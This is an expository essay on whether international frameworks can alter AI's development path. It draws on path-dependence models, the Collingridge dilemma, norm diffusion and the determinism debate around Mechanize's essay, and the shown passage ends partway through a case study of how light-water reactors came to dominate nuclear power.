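# Can international frameworks change the path of AI development?

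## What it means for a technology's path to be open or fixed

An international framework is an arrangement through which several states try to influence how people develop or use a technology. It may be a treaty, a jointly funded laboratory, an inspection agency or an unwritten rule that governments come to expect one another to follow. Some people think developers of artificial intelligence (AI) will build much the same systems at much the same time whatever institutions do. Others think an early choice by a few states can change the outcome for decades.

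The disagreement is hard to settle while "the path" of a technology can mean several things: whether anyone builds it, when they build it, in what order and design it arrives, and who controls it and benefits from it. These can vary separately. In the 1890s, steam engines, electric motors and petrol engines competed to power the automobile, as the economist W. Brian Arthur recounts in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). It is easier to imagine the twentieth century with steam cars than without motor vehicles. A treaty could likewise determine who owns a technology without changing when it arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in the essay *Differential technological development*, similarly says that it matters not only whether a technology is developed but also "when it is developed ...".

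Technological determinism is the view that physical constraints and competition fix which technologies people build, and roughly when, whatever anyone chooses. The term often also covers the claim that technology in turn organises society, and Middlebury College's *Technological Determinism*, a wiki entry, treats the two as a single theory. But someone can hold one without the other, for example by believing that television transformed politics and that regulators could have given it a different form. Only the claim about what people build bears on international frameworks, and people can accept it in part. Some writers now think that whether and when AI is built is fixed, but they could still think that its design and ownership are open.

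Differential technological development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The working paper *Differential technology development* cites low-emission energy as a precedent, since governments have pushed it forward as a lower-risk substitute for older technologies. The idea is compatible with much of the determinist view, because it does not require anyone to stop a technology for good. A delay of a few years may be enough if a defence arrives in the meantime, but somebody has to know in advance which technology is the defence.

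### How an early choice can last

A process is path dependent when early events change its long-run outcome. The usual cause is increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. This can happen because engineers improve the technology with experience, or because users benefit from using what others use. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more valuable to one railway when more connecting railways use it.

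Arthur built a simple model of such a process. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when their old machine wears out, and cannot wait. Half of them favour A and half favour B, in random order. Each buyer knows what both technologies would yield at that moment and chooses the better one. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win the market. Arthur used letters for the payoffs, and the numbers below replace them for illustration.

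| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who favours A | 10 + earlier purchases of A | 5 + earlier purchases of B |
| Buyer who favours B | 5 + earlier purchases of A | 10 + earlier purchases of B |

At first all buyers take their favourite, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each purchase, like a running count of heads minus tails. Suppose A is ahead by 10 purchases to 4 and the next buyer favours B. That buyer would get 10 + 4 = 14 from B but 5 + 10 = 15 from A, and so takes A. Everyone afterwards also takes A, because each purchase widens the gap. (At a lead of 5 the payoffs tie, and the buyer keeps to the favourite.) Once either option leads by 6, therefore, all later buyers choose it. This is lock-in, a state in which one option's lead is so large that no one will accept the loss from switching.

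The mathematics of coin tosses gives the odds. If A starts with a lead of *k*, between –6 and 6, then

chance that A wins = (6 + *k*) / 12

and lock-in takes (6 – *k*) × (6 + *k*) purchases on average. From a level start each option wins with probability 1/2, after 36 purchases on average. Suppose an institution buys the first three units of A before anyone else arrives. The chance that A wins rises to 9/12, or 3/4. Five units would raise it to 11/12 and six would settle the matter. Three units are few beside the thousands of purchases that may follow, and yet they turn an even contest into odds of three to one. They do not guarantee the result. One time in four B still wins, so a single failure is weak evidence that an institution had no influence, and a single success is weak evidence that it had much.

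Delay raises the subsidy needed to change the path. When A leads by 6, a buyer who favours B gets 1 more from A than from B, so a subsidy on B must exceed 1 to win that buyer back. When A leads by 20, the subsidy must exceed 15. Even that only keeps the lead steady on average, because the half of buyers who favour A still choose it. To win them over as well, the subsidy must exceed 25. Three free units of B would have changed the odds greatly at the start, but now they would leave A ahead by 17, and the next buyer would choose A regardless of taste.

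All this depends on increasing returns. Without the extra 1 for each earlier purchase, buyers who favour A always buy A and buyers who favour B always buy B. The institution's three units then give A about 53 of the first 103 purchases, or 51.5 percent, and about 5,003 of the first 10,003, so the early purchases end up having almost no effect on A's share. If returns diminish, so that each earlier purchase takes 1 away, the correction is stronger, because every buyer chooses B once A leads by 6, and the lead can never grow beyond that.

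Arthur left open the empirical question of how much of the real economy works like this, and he gave examples that don't. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market into the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton. Two technologies may also share a market indefinitely if the gains from experience run out for both. The model leaves out patents, pricing strategy and buyers who look ahead, all of which matter in most modern industries. It has still been applied to real cases. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990), for example, uses it to explain how light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power.

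Arthur advised governments to tilt the process at the outset, and only where they have a clear favourite. Increasing returns make early action powerful, but it can still be a mistake. Arthur recognised that nobody may know early on which technology will turn out better in the long run, and that exploring every alternative also costs money.

### Acting early means acting on little knowledge

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the same difficulty in 1980 in terms of harm. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This is the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996)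 retells his example of the car. In 1908 anyone could easily have altered the car's design or use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today everybody knows about these, but whole economies depend on the car.

Collingridge thought forecasting was hopeless and advised making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little expense. That means keeping several technical options alive and avoiding dependence on a few large, specialised installations. Croy replied that flexibility costs money, and that someone who cannot foresee harms cannot judge how much flexibility to pay for either. He added that most technologies fall between total ignorance of their consequences and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car of 1990 was new in a sense, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car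 in 1908. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma a trade-off that is more severe in some cases than in others, rather than a proof that controlling technology is impossible.

The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the record refutes the extreme form of the dilemma, though the underlying tension is real and common. Regulators did well when a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with known pollutants from a new process. They also did well with civil aviation, where nobody could calculate every risk but a limited number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection.

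Research has been easier to restrain than finished products. In the 1970s, biologists paused early experiments in recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger, and then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. Public funding and a small, close community of researchers made this possible. According to the article, the good outcome may have been partly luck, because nobody could put a firm number on the risk beforehand.

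The harder cases include harms that work through people's behaviour and technologies with no clear boundary. The article puts AI in the second group, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each name covers many different activities, so a rule based on the name can easily restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. The article predates today's general-purpose models, but anyone drafting a treaty on AI still faces this problem of definition.

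### When governments can act

Even a government that knows what it wants cannot act whenever it likes. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises a framework that the political scientist John Kingdon proposed in 1984 to explain why. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently: problems competing for attention, solutions that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood or a change of government. Major change becomes possible in a policy window, a usually brief period when someone can join the three. The people who join them are called policy entrepreneurs, and they have often spent years promoting a solution and waiting for a problem to attach it to.

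A policy window can close without anyone making a decision. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, summarizing Kingdon's work, says this happens when a crisis passes, the problem seems to have gone away, key people leave, or nobody settles on a single proposal. Scholars have applied the framework in hundreds of articles, and DeLeo and his co-authors acknowledge the complaint that many of these articles define its terms loosely. Its weakness here is that almost any success looks in hindsight as if somebody used a window. The idea is more informative when there is independent evidence that the chance was limited, such as a failed attempt a few years later.

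A governance window is a limited period in which costs, interests or attention allow people to set up a rule or institution. The term is broader than Kingdon's policy window. Arthur's market has such a window, which closes when one option's lead reaches 6, and it may close while no government is paying attention. A crisis can also lead every government to negotiate after the costly investments have been made. A framework is most likely to change a technology's design when political attention comes before lock-in, which is not guaranteed.

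### How a rule of conduct spreads

A framework with no binding rule, or with one that nobody can enforce, may still work through a norm, a shared expectation about proper conduct that may or may not be written into law. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, committed individuals and organisations persuade some states to adopt the norm. In the second, cascade, other states quickly follow because they seek legitimacy, conformity or esteem and because earlier adopters put pressure on them. In the third, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

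A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. From the studies available to them, Finnemore and Sikkink judged that a norm rarely tips before about a third of all states have adopted it. The campaign for women's suffrage began with the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and took until 1930 to win over twenty states, roughly that share. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, some without any pressure from a movement at home. The campaign against anti-personnel land mines went much faster. Sixty states supported it in May 1997, and 124 backed the treaty that December.

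The spread of a norm resembles Arthur's market in that each adoption makes the next more likely. But Arthur's buyers all count equally, while some states matter far more than others to the spread of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, so a country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them. Britain and France were producers, and their support in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade, which went ahead without the United States. Finnemore and Sikkink also had no theory for predicting when a norm would tip, and many norms never do. The temperance movement, for example, shared many of its organisers with the campaign for women's suffrage but failed to win over enough states.

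The number of signatures on an agreement is also weak evidence of how states behave. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguished the existence of a norm from any change in what states do, and looked for the norm in how governments justify themselves. The United States kept using land mines in South Korea but felt obliged to explain why, which is evidence both that the norm existed and that it had not stopped the practice. For a technology, the conduct that matters is what laboratories build and what governments deploy.

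### Questions for each case

Showing that an institution changed a technology's path requires estimating what would probably have happened without it, which is the hardest part to establish. Historians often explain why one technology won by pointing to its superiority, but Arthur warned that under increasing returns the superiority may be a result of winning. After a century of development, petrol engines are far better than steam engines for cars. Arthur cited engineering studies from the 1970s suggesting that a properly developed steam car might have done as well, but nobody tested this on an industrial scale. Better evidence of what would have happened comes from what rivals were already planning, what countries outside the institution did, and what the same firms or governments did before it began.

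Judging whether an institution changed a technology's path also requires identifying what changed, which could be whether the technology exists, its timing, its order or design, or who controls it and benefits from it. An institution that failed to prevent a technology may still have altered who could use it. Counting treaties or members doesn't show which of these changed. The size of the change also matters, and can be measured in years of delay, market share or the number of countries with access. Three early purchases in Arthur's market move the odds by 25 percentage points, while the same three purchases have almost no effect in a market without increasing returns.

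The last question is how long the change persisted. Under increasing returns, the effect of an institution's early purchases may last after it stops buying, because later buyers keep choosing the technology for their own reasons. But a ban on something that states or companies still want holds only as long as somebody monitors compliance and penalizes violations. Once that effort lapses, the technology may resume its old course.

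## The argument that AI's path is already fixed

A determinist would say that a ban that works only while governments enforce it was never going to change much. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this view to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job in the economy. They think people will build much the same things in much the same order and "in roughly the same way", whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can slow but can't stop from reaching the valley floor.

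The essay closes by inviting software engineers to join the company. This business interest doesn't refute the argument, but the invitation shows that the determinism has limits. Barnett and his co-authors want to hasten full automation because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth. Nobody can hasten something whose date is fixed, so they evidently regard the timing as at least partly open. They firmly claim only that full automation will come and that AI tools which merely assist people will not hold it off.

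### Simultaneous invention and separate civilisations

Barnett and colleagues cite the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues add an example from AI: judging by the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around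 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

If Hall had given up chemistry in 1885, the world would probably have had cheap aluminium at much the same time. This is good evidence that a single inventor seldom determines whether a technology appears, and often doesn't determine when. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a rule that binds every laboratory in a field has a far larger effect than the loss of one inventor. The history of the telephone also suggests that small events can affect who controls a technology. The patent office recorded Bell's application as the fifth of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. The world would have had telephones in either case, but the order of filing may have helped to decide who owned the invention.

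Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out inventions that appeared centuries after they became possible. In Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes his chart of more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections between them. He finds that inventions always descend from something earlier, which supports the idea that some must precede others. But prerequisites determine only the earliest date at which an invention could appear. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, but the first evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after mechanical clocks appeared in Europe.

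When Hernán Cortés reached the Americas in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and his co-authors also infer from such similarities that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, uses the wheel as a counterexample in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya built a raised, paved road over sixty miles long at Coba but had no wheeled vehicles. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but handcarts and wheelbarrows need none. The example counts against the view that a useful technology follows quickly once people have the idea. It is weaker evidence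 against a claim about the very long run, since carts did eventually come to Mexico. The Spanish, who brought them, also had ocean-going ships and guns. The Aztecs had neither, and this difference in when the two societies acquired technologies helped decide who would rule the country.

Another reply, *No True Scotland*, questions the choice of societies. If a society counts as a civilisation because it has monumental buildings, roads and a standing army, then all civilisations have these things by definition. Drago adds that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states at all. These objections leave a claim about broad kinds of technology over thousands of years. That claim is relevant to whether people will build advanced AI at some point, but treaties operate over years or decades, and two technologies that look alike to an archaeologist may differ in every way that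 matters to negotiators.

### Bans that failed and bans that held

The case against deliberate restraint rests on past failures. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing in the 15th and 16th centuries but did not stop the growth of Protestantism. In the early 19th century Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs to continental Europe and the United States. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a back door for the authorities. The policy collapsed within five years because encryption software was spreading over the internet.

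These were all policies of single governments, or of several acting separately, and people at home or abroad stood to gain by evading them. They show how hard it is for one country to keep a useful technology to itself, but they are not tests of an agreement among all the countries able to build it. The list also leaves out controls that lasted. China kept silk-making from spreading westward for centuries, despite the enormous rewards for copying it. The secret eventually got out, so this too was a delay, but the delay determined who profited from silk for many generations.

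Governments have held back a few technologies altogether, and Barnett and colleagues offer two explanations. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams could replace it at a similar cost. Human cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone much of an advantage, so the fact that one generation has abstained from it proves little. They expect every attempt to forgo a technology to fail if it brings quick, overwhelming gains and has no close substitute, and they treat nuclear weapons as the real test. They concede that, for such a technology, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible".

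In their view, AI is one of these unstoppable technologies. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They argue that the same reasoning applies to almost every job, so a country that declines to automate will fall far behind the others. This is a strong reason to expect that somebody will want full automation, but it leaves open who would own the robots, what safeguards they would have and whether they would arrive in ten years or forty. The concession about delay is therefore a large one, because a delay of thirty years would give people that much longer to prepare.

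Drago also objects that nobody could prove the thesis wrong. If a technology appears, its supporters can say that it was inevitable. If it doesn't, they can say that it offered no decisive advantage, or that its time has not yet come. This is a fair criticism of the opening claim, which has no dates and relies on the word "roughly". It is less fair to the two explanations for restraint, because an observer can check how good the substitutes are and how soon the benefits would arrive before knowing what governments will do. If the major powers agreed that a certain weapon was decisive and irreplaceable, and all of them went without it for fifty years although they could have built it, that would be strong evidence against these explanations. If the explanations are right, history should also show that restraint works best where substitutes are close at hand, as they eventually were for the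 chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Competition and the limits of choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe had put forward a more careful kind of determinism ten years earlier, in his doctoral research and a 2015 article. He was trying to reconcile two bodies of scholarship. Historians who study an invention closely see people arguing over rival designs, any of which might have won, while scholars who study change over centuries see trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks each group is right at the scale it studies.

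Dafoe explained the link between them to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in 2025, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. A group of people can at first live and build as it likes, but it needs resources to keep going and eventually has to compete for them with other groups through trade or war. If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the rest must adopt it too or lose ground. Other scholars had said that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe's answer is that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can therefore have a wide choice for a while, even if the world as a whole has little choice in the long run.

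Dafoe's example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years, brought gun-making under central control, paid gunsmiths not to make guns and wanted little contact with the outside world. Dafoe overstates the result when he says that Japan lost the technology entirely, since some matchlock guns remained, but the country did fall well behind Europe. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Competition eventually forced Japan to change, but the sea had protected the country long enough for its policy to last two centuries.

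Japan had turned away from guns on its own, while Europe went on improving them. Dafoe's mechanism works only if at least one competitor adopts the technology. If every serious competitor agreed not to, the pressure would ease for as long as the agreement held. An agreement without one of the major powers would leave its members in the position of Japan in 1853. His theory is a better argument against restraint by one country than against an international framework. Dafoe himself says that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could use AI only where that was safe, even if developers had not fully solved the problem of making AI do what they intend.

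Jan Kulveit, who studies the risks of AI, objected to the Mechanize essay on similar grounds. He argued that humanity coordinates poorly now but can get better at it, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. Most of the other replies concern timing, design or control, but Kulveit's also concerns whether anyone builds a technology that would give its owner a decisive advantage. Past failures of restraint are weak evidence against him if they happened because governments could not bargain well or check on one another, and if governments can improve at both.

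AI itself might help rivals coordinate. In a negotiation, each side hides how much it would concede because it fears the other will exploit the information, so they miss deals that would benefit both. Dafoe suggests that each side could send an AI delegate into a sealed system that releases only a proposed agreement. But he also says trust might be harder to establish between AI systems than between people, because their goals may be stranger and neither side will want to let the other inspect its model. Kulveit describes a race between people building tools for coordination and people building AI that makes human labour worthless. His argument shows that past failures to coordinate need not continue, but it doesn't show that coordination will improve soon enough.

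### Changing the order and the timing

Governments can sometimes add to the available substitutes, which determinists take as given in their rule. Drago cites wind and solar power, which governments subsidised when neither could compete with fossil fuels. Now both can. This resembles Arthur's market, in which early purchases improve a technology for later buyers. The subsidies did not eliminate coal and oil, so the example concerns timing and order. It still weakens the determinist case, because a technology that nobody can restrain today may become easier to restrain once someone has paid for an alternative.

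The American moon landings also show that a government can build something long before a market would pay for it. Drago credits the programme with giving the integrated circuit a stable early market. He is right that this was a choice, but two rival powers made it under Cold War pressure. The example fits Dafoe's account of competition at least as well as it fits the hope that countries can direct technology together.

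Dafoe doubts that people can often usefully change the order in which technologies are developed. It should have been possible with seat belts, which someone could have invented before the car. Usually, though, someone has to identify two workable paths and foresee where each leads. Identifying them is hard because any company that knew the next viable step would already be taking it, and foreseeing where they lead is harder. Dafoe also thinks that many claims of path dependence are overstated, including the claim that solar power or electric cars would have succeeded early with more investment. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested a moderate version in which electric cars became practical five or ten years sooner, which seems a more reasonable size of effect to look for.

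Dafoe points to computing power as the reason the timing of AI breakthroughs may be fairly rigid. Researchers understood the basic methods for training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it is cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody will soon find what works. A breakthrough can't come much before that point and is unlikely to come long after it. This is a better argument than the list of double inventions because it gives a cause that applies to AI in particular. A framework could also act on that cause, since the timing would shift if governments limited access to large amounts of computing power.

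Researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies needed something like it anyway, because an assistant that ignores its instructions is a bad product. Dafoe guesses that without the safety researchers the method might have come two years later. If he is right, they brought the method forward by about two years, and that is the effect to credit them with, however important the method itself is. The cases that follow also require separating the effect of an effort from the importance of what it produced.

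Drago believes that individual choices have had a far larger effect on AI. Google published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a non-profit, without expecting a return. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that these decisions brought the world decades closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. His evidence is that experts now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2020. But experts may have changed their minds because AGI turned out to be easier to build than they thought, in which case their forecasts would be weak evidence for the effect of those decisions.

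He also thinks that developers could still favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them. Few people can advance the most capable systems, so their preferences count, and workers will pay for tools that keep them employed. This demand weakens as people lose their jobs and their buying power, so early action is important. The argument about demand is plausible, but it doesn't establish that a person with an AI assistant will continue to outperform an AI working alone. Barnett and his co-authors predict the opposite.

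Even if the destination is fixed, the route can have large consequences. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a self-described technodeterminist, compares how countries left the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern such an empire forever, so America, India, Canada and Australia would have become independent at some point. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully. Independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, and the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. Someone can therefore accept most of determinism and still care a great deal about treaties, although the comparison doesn't establish how much an institution can influence the route to advanced AI.

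### Whether a change could last

Even if a framework changes when AI arrives or who controls it, a sceptic can reply that the effect will fade over centuries, as the effects of most decisions do. Philosophers who care about the very long run call this "washing out", and many of them make an exception only for human extinction. William MacAskill argues against this view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He looks for events that could easily have gone another way, whose effects would last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and which predictably make the future better or worse.

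MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of the world locked in when there was once real uncertainty about its long-run outcome, but only a much smaller set of outcomes remains likely. This definition is broader than lock-in in Arthur's market, where buyers stay with one option because switching costs too much. It also covers a government that could change its laws at any time but never will.

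History seems to be on the sceptic's side, since empires and creeds have come and gone. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles. Rulers have lost their hold on the future because they die, because they can't choose the values of the next generation, and because the institutions they leave behind drift from their original purpose. AGI could change the last of these. Following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, he describes how a dominant power might make a constitution permanent:

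1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI the means of enforcement, for example by designing all military and police AI to obey the constitution and to refer disputes to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check whether the versions in use have drifted from their goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

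Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way. Each would have to verify that all the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty, which would require a far better understanding of how AI models work internally than anyone has today. If this became possible, the treaty would not depend on governments continuing to enforce it.

MacAskill also suggests that leaders might live indefinitely, design successors who share their values, or alter their own minds so that their views never change. Outside disruption might become rarer if one country came to dominate the world, if defence became much easier than attack, or if no important technologies were left to discover. A government could also become permanent in stages, using ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those to secure forty more, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". In a shorter version,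 Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid self-reinforcing growth in AI capability, begins within ten years at more than one in three.

Overall, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose three independent and equally important coin tosses will decide how good the future is. Each contributes a third of the variance, so the variance falls by a third once the first coin lands. On this estimate, the events of this century are about as important as that first coin, or half as important as everything afterwards. The standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, falls by only about 18 percent because it is the square root of the variance.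 MacAskill attributes most of the fall in variance to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover, so those causes would account for more than a sixth of the original variance.

He bases the estimate on his own judgement rather than a model. A fall in variance also doesn't show that things will go well, or that anyone can choose the result. But the estimate is compatible with most of what Barnett and his co-authors believe about technology. If full automation is coming regardless, who controls it when it comes may be the most lasting thing a framework could affect.

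In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) raised several objections to an earlier book of MacAskill's that also apply here. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values still change. Software can last forever, yet it decays as the systems around it change. Immortality doesn't lead to domination either, since immortals could go on competing. MacAskill's scheme partly answers the point about changing values, because later versions can be compared with the stored original. However, even an exact copy of an old AGI would have to interpret its constitution in situations that its makers never imagined.

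A reader's comment on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, MacAskill's summary of the argument, goes further. The reader suggests that the power to redesign minds should speed up change, and that those who fix their values will lose to those who can still adapt. The comment uses the competition Dafoe describes as a reason to doubt permanence. This objection is strong as long as there are serious competitors, so MacAskill has to answer that competition will end, either because one power wins or because nobody can conquer anyone else. Both the claim that AI can't be restrained and the claim that nothing can be made permanent therefore depend heavily on whether states keep competing as they have until now.

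An international framework might end that competition, and Hanson thought ending it would be dangerous. A central body powerful enough to stop countries from imposing their values on the world could also impose its own. A treaty enforced by AGI would carry the same risk. Collingridge advised governments to make decisions whose mistakes they could easily undo. If a treaty's members could never amend it, they would be unable to correct its drafters' mistakes.

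## How one reactor design came to dominate nuclear power

When governments chose how to generate nuclear power, they made the kind of early choice that Collingridge warned is hard to reverse. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, engineers discussed roughly 100 types of reactor that were not obviously impractical. By a second conference in 1958, they were seriously considering about 12. By the early 1980s, one family, the light-water reactor, made up about 80 percent of the power reactors built or under construction. The economist Robin Cowan traced this outcome largely to the United States Navy, which needed an engine for submarines. American companies then took the design abroad, with help from two international programmes.

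### Three kinds of reactor

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei and keep the reaction going. In most reactors, a material called the moderator slows these neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. The main designs differ in their moderator, coolant and fuel.

| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Usual fuel |
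|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium |
| Heavy water (Canada's Candu) | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium |
| Gas-graphite (early British and French plants) | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium |

Ordinary water is cheap, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel needs extra uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily. Raising the share of uranium-235, called enrichment, requires large and expensive plants. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, absorbs few neutrons and so works with natural uranium. But it makes up only about one part in 5,000 of ordinary water and is expensive to separate. Graphite also works with natural uranium, but the reactors are bulky.

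A country with no enriched uranium therefore had to choose heavy water or graphite. In the 1950s, the United States had a near monopoly on enrichment in the West. *From Military to Early Civilian Applications* (Di Nucci, 2019) calls the supply of enriched uranium arguably the most crucial factor in the American design's success. Britain and France had little enriched uranium, and their gas-graphite reactors could make the plutonium they wanted for weapons. Military needs influenced the choice of reactor in all three countries.

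### The navy's head start

Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine's hull. He chose the pressurised-water reactor, a light-water design that keeps its water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. Westinghouse had a prototype running in 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* got under way on nuclear power in January 1955. The navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor from General Electric in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, but replaced it with a pressurised-water reactor after repeated trouble. By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction. Both companies brought what they had learned to the civilian market, where General Electric sold the boiling-water reactor, the other main light-water type.

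Rickover's influence is easy to exaggerate. The Soviet Union independently developed pressurised-water reactors for its own submarines, which suggests that the design suits submarines well and that another American officer might also have chosen it. But a submarine needs a compact engine and a navy can afford an expensive one, while a power station has plenty of room and must compete with coal on price. On land, the Soviet Union built pressurised-water reactors but also large graphite ones, including those at Chernobyl.

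Early cost estimates did little to settle which reactor design was best for generating electricity. Cowan cites a 1954 summary by Theodore Stern that put the cost per kilowatt-hour at 6.4 mills (0.64 cents) for a boiling-water reactor, 6.5 for a fast breeder (which makes more fuel than it uses), 6.8 for a pressurised-water reactor and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. Stern warned that even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 mills might be within the margin of uncertainty.

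After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American leaders soon wanted a civilian power station built quickly, to show that the United States also led in the peaceful uses of the atom. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear technology, wanted to do more research first but was overruled. The government dropped plans for nuclear-powered surface ships to free money for the project and put Rickover's team in charge. The 60-megawatt pressurised-water station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. With more time, the United States might have compared several designs at full scale, but it was in a hurry and built the one that was ready.

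The commission did later test other types. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* (Vine, 2011) describes three rounds of demonstration plants announced between 1955 and 1957, including sodium-cooled, heavy-water, gas-cooled and breeder reactors. Many worked and a few failed, but generally none could compete with fossil fuels on cost. Vine thinks these early programmes helped engineers drop options that were too difficult, less safe or uneconomic. Some of the narrowing from 100 types was therefore a sensible response to evidence, although light-water reactors had already received years of naval funding before these trials.

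### How the design reached Europe

President Eisenhower launched the Atoms for Peace programme in a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed an international pool of nuclear material for peaceful use, and the speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), now best known for its inspections. The United States set aside 200 kilograms of uranium-235 for research abroad. By the end of 1961 it had 37 bilateral agreements in force and had made 24 grants available for research reactors and laboratory equipment. This gave many countries a way into a field that the United States had kept secret since the war.

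The programme with the most direct effect on reactor design came through Euratom, the atomic energy community that France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries set up in 1958. France hoped, in part, that Euratom would spread its gas-graphite reactor across Europe. But that November Euratom and the United States agreed to build about 1,000 megawatts of American-type plants in the six countries, most of it by the end of 1963. Under Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958), the United States offered:

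- a credit of up to $135 million towards an estimated construction cost of $350 million;
- up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235, with the option of paying later, which is enough for about 1,000 tonnes of fuel enriched to 3 percent;
- reprocessing of used fuel, and a commitment to buy surplus plutonium for up to ten years;
- about $50 million for research over five years, which Euratom would match.

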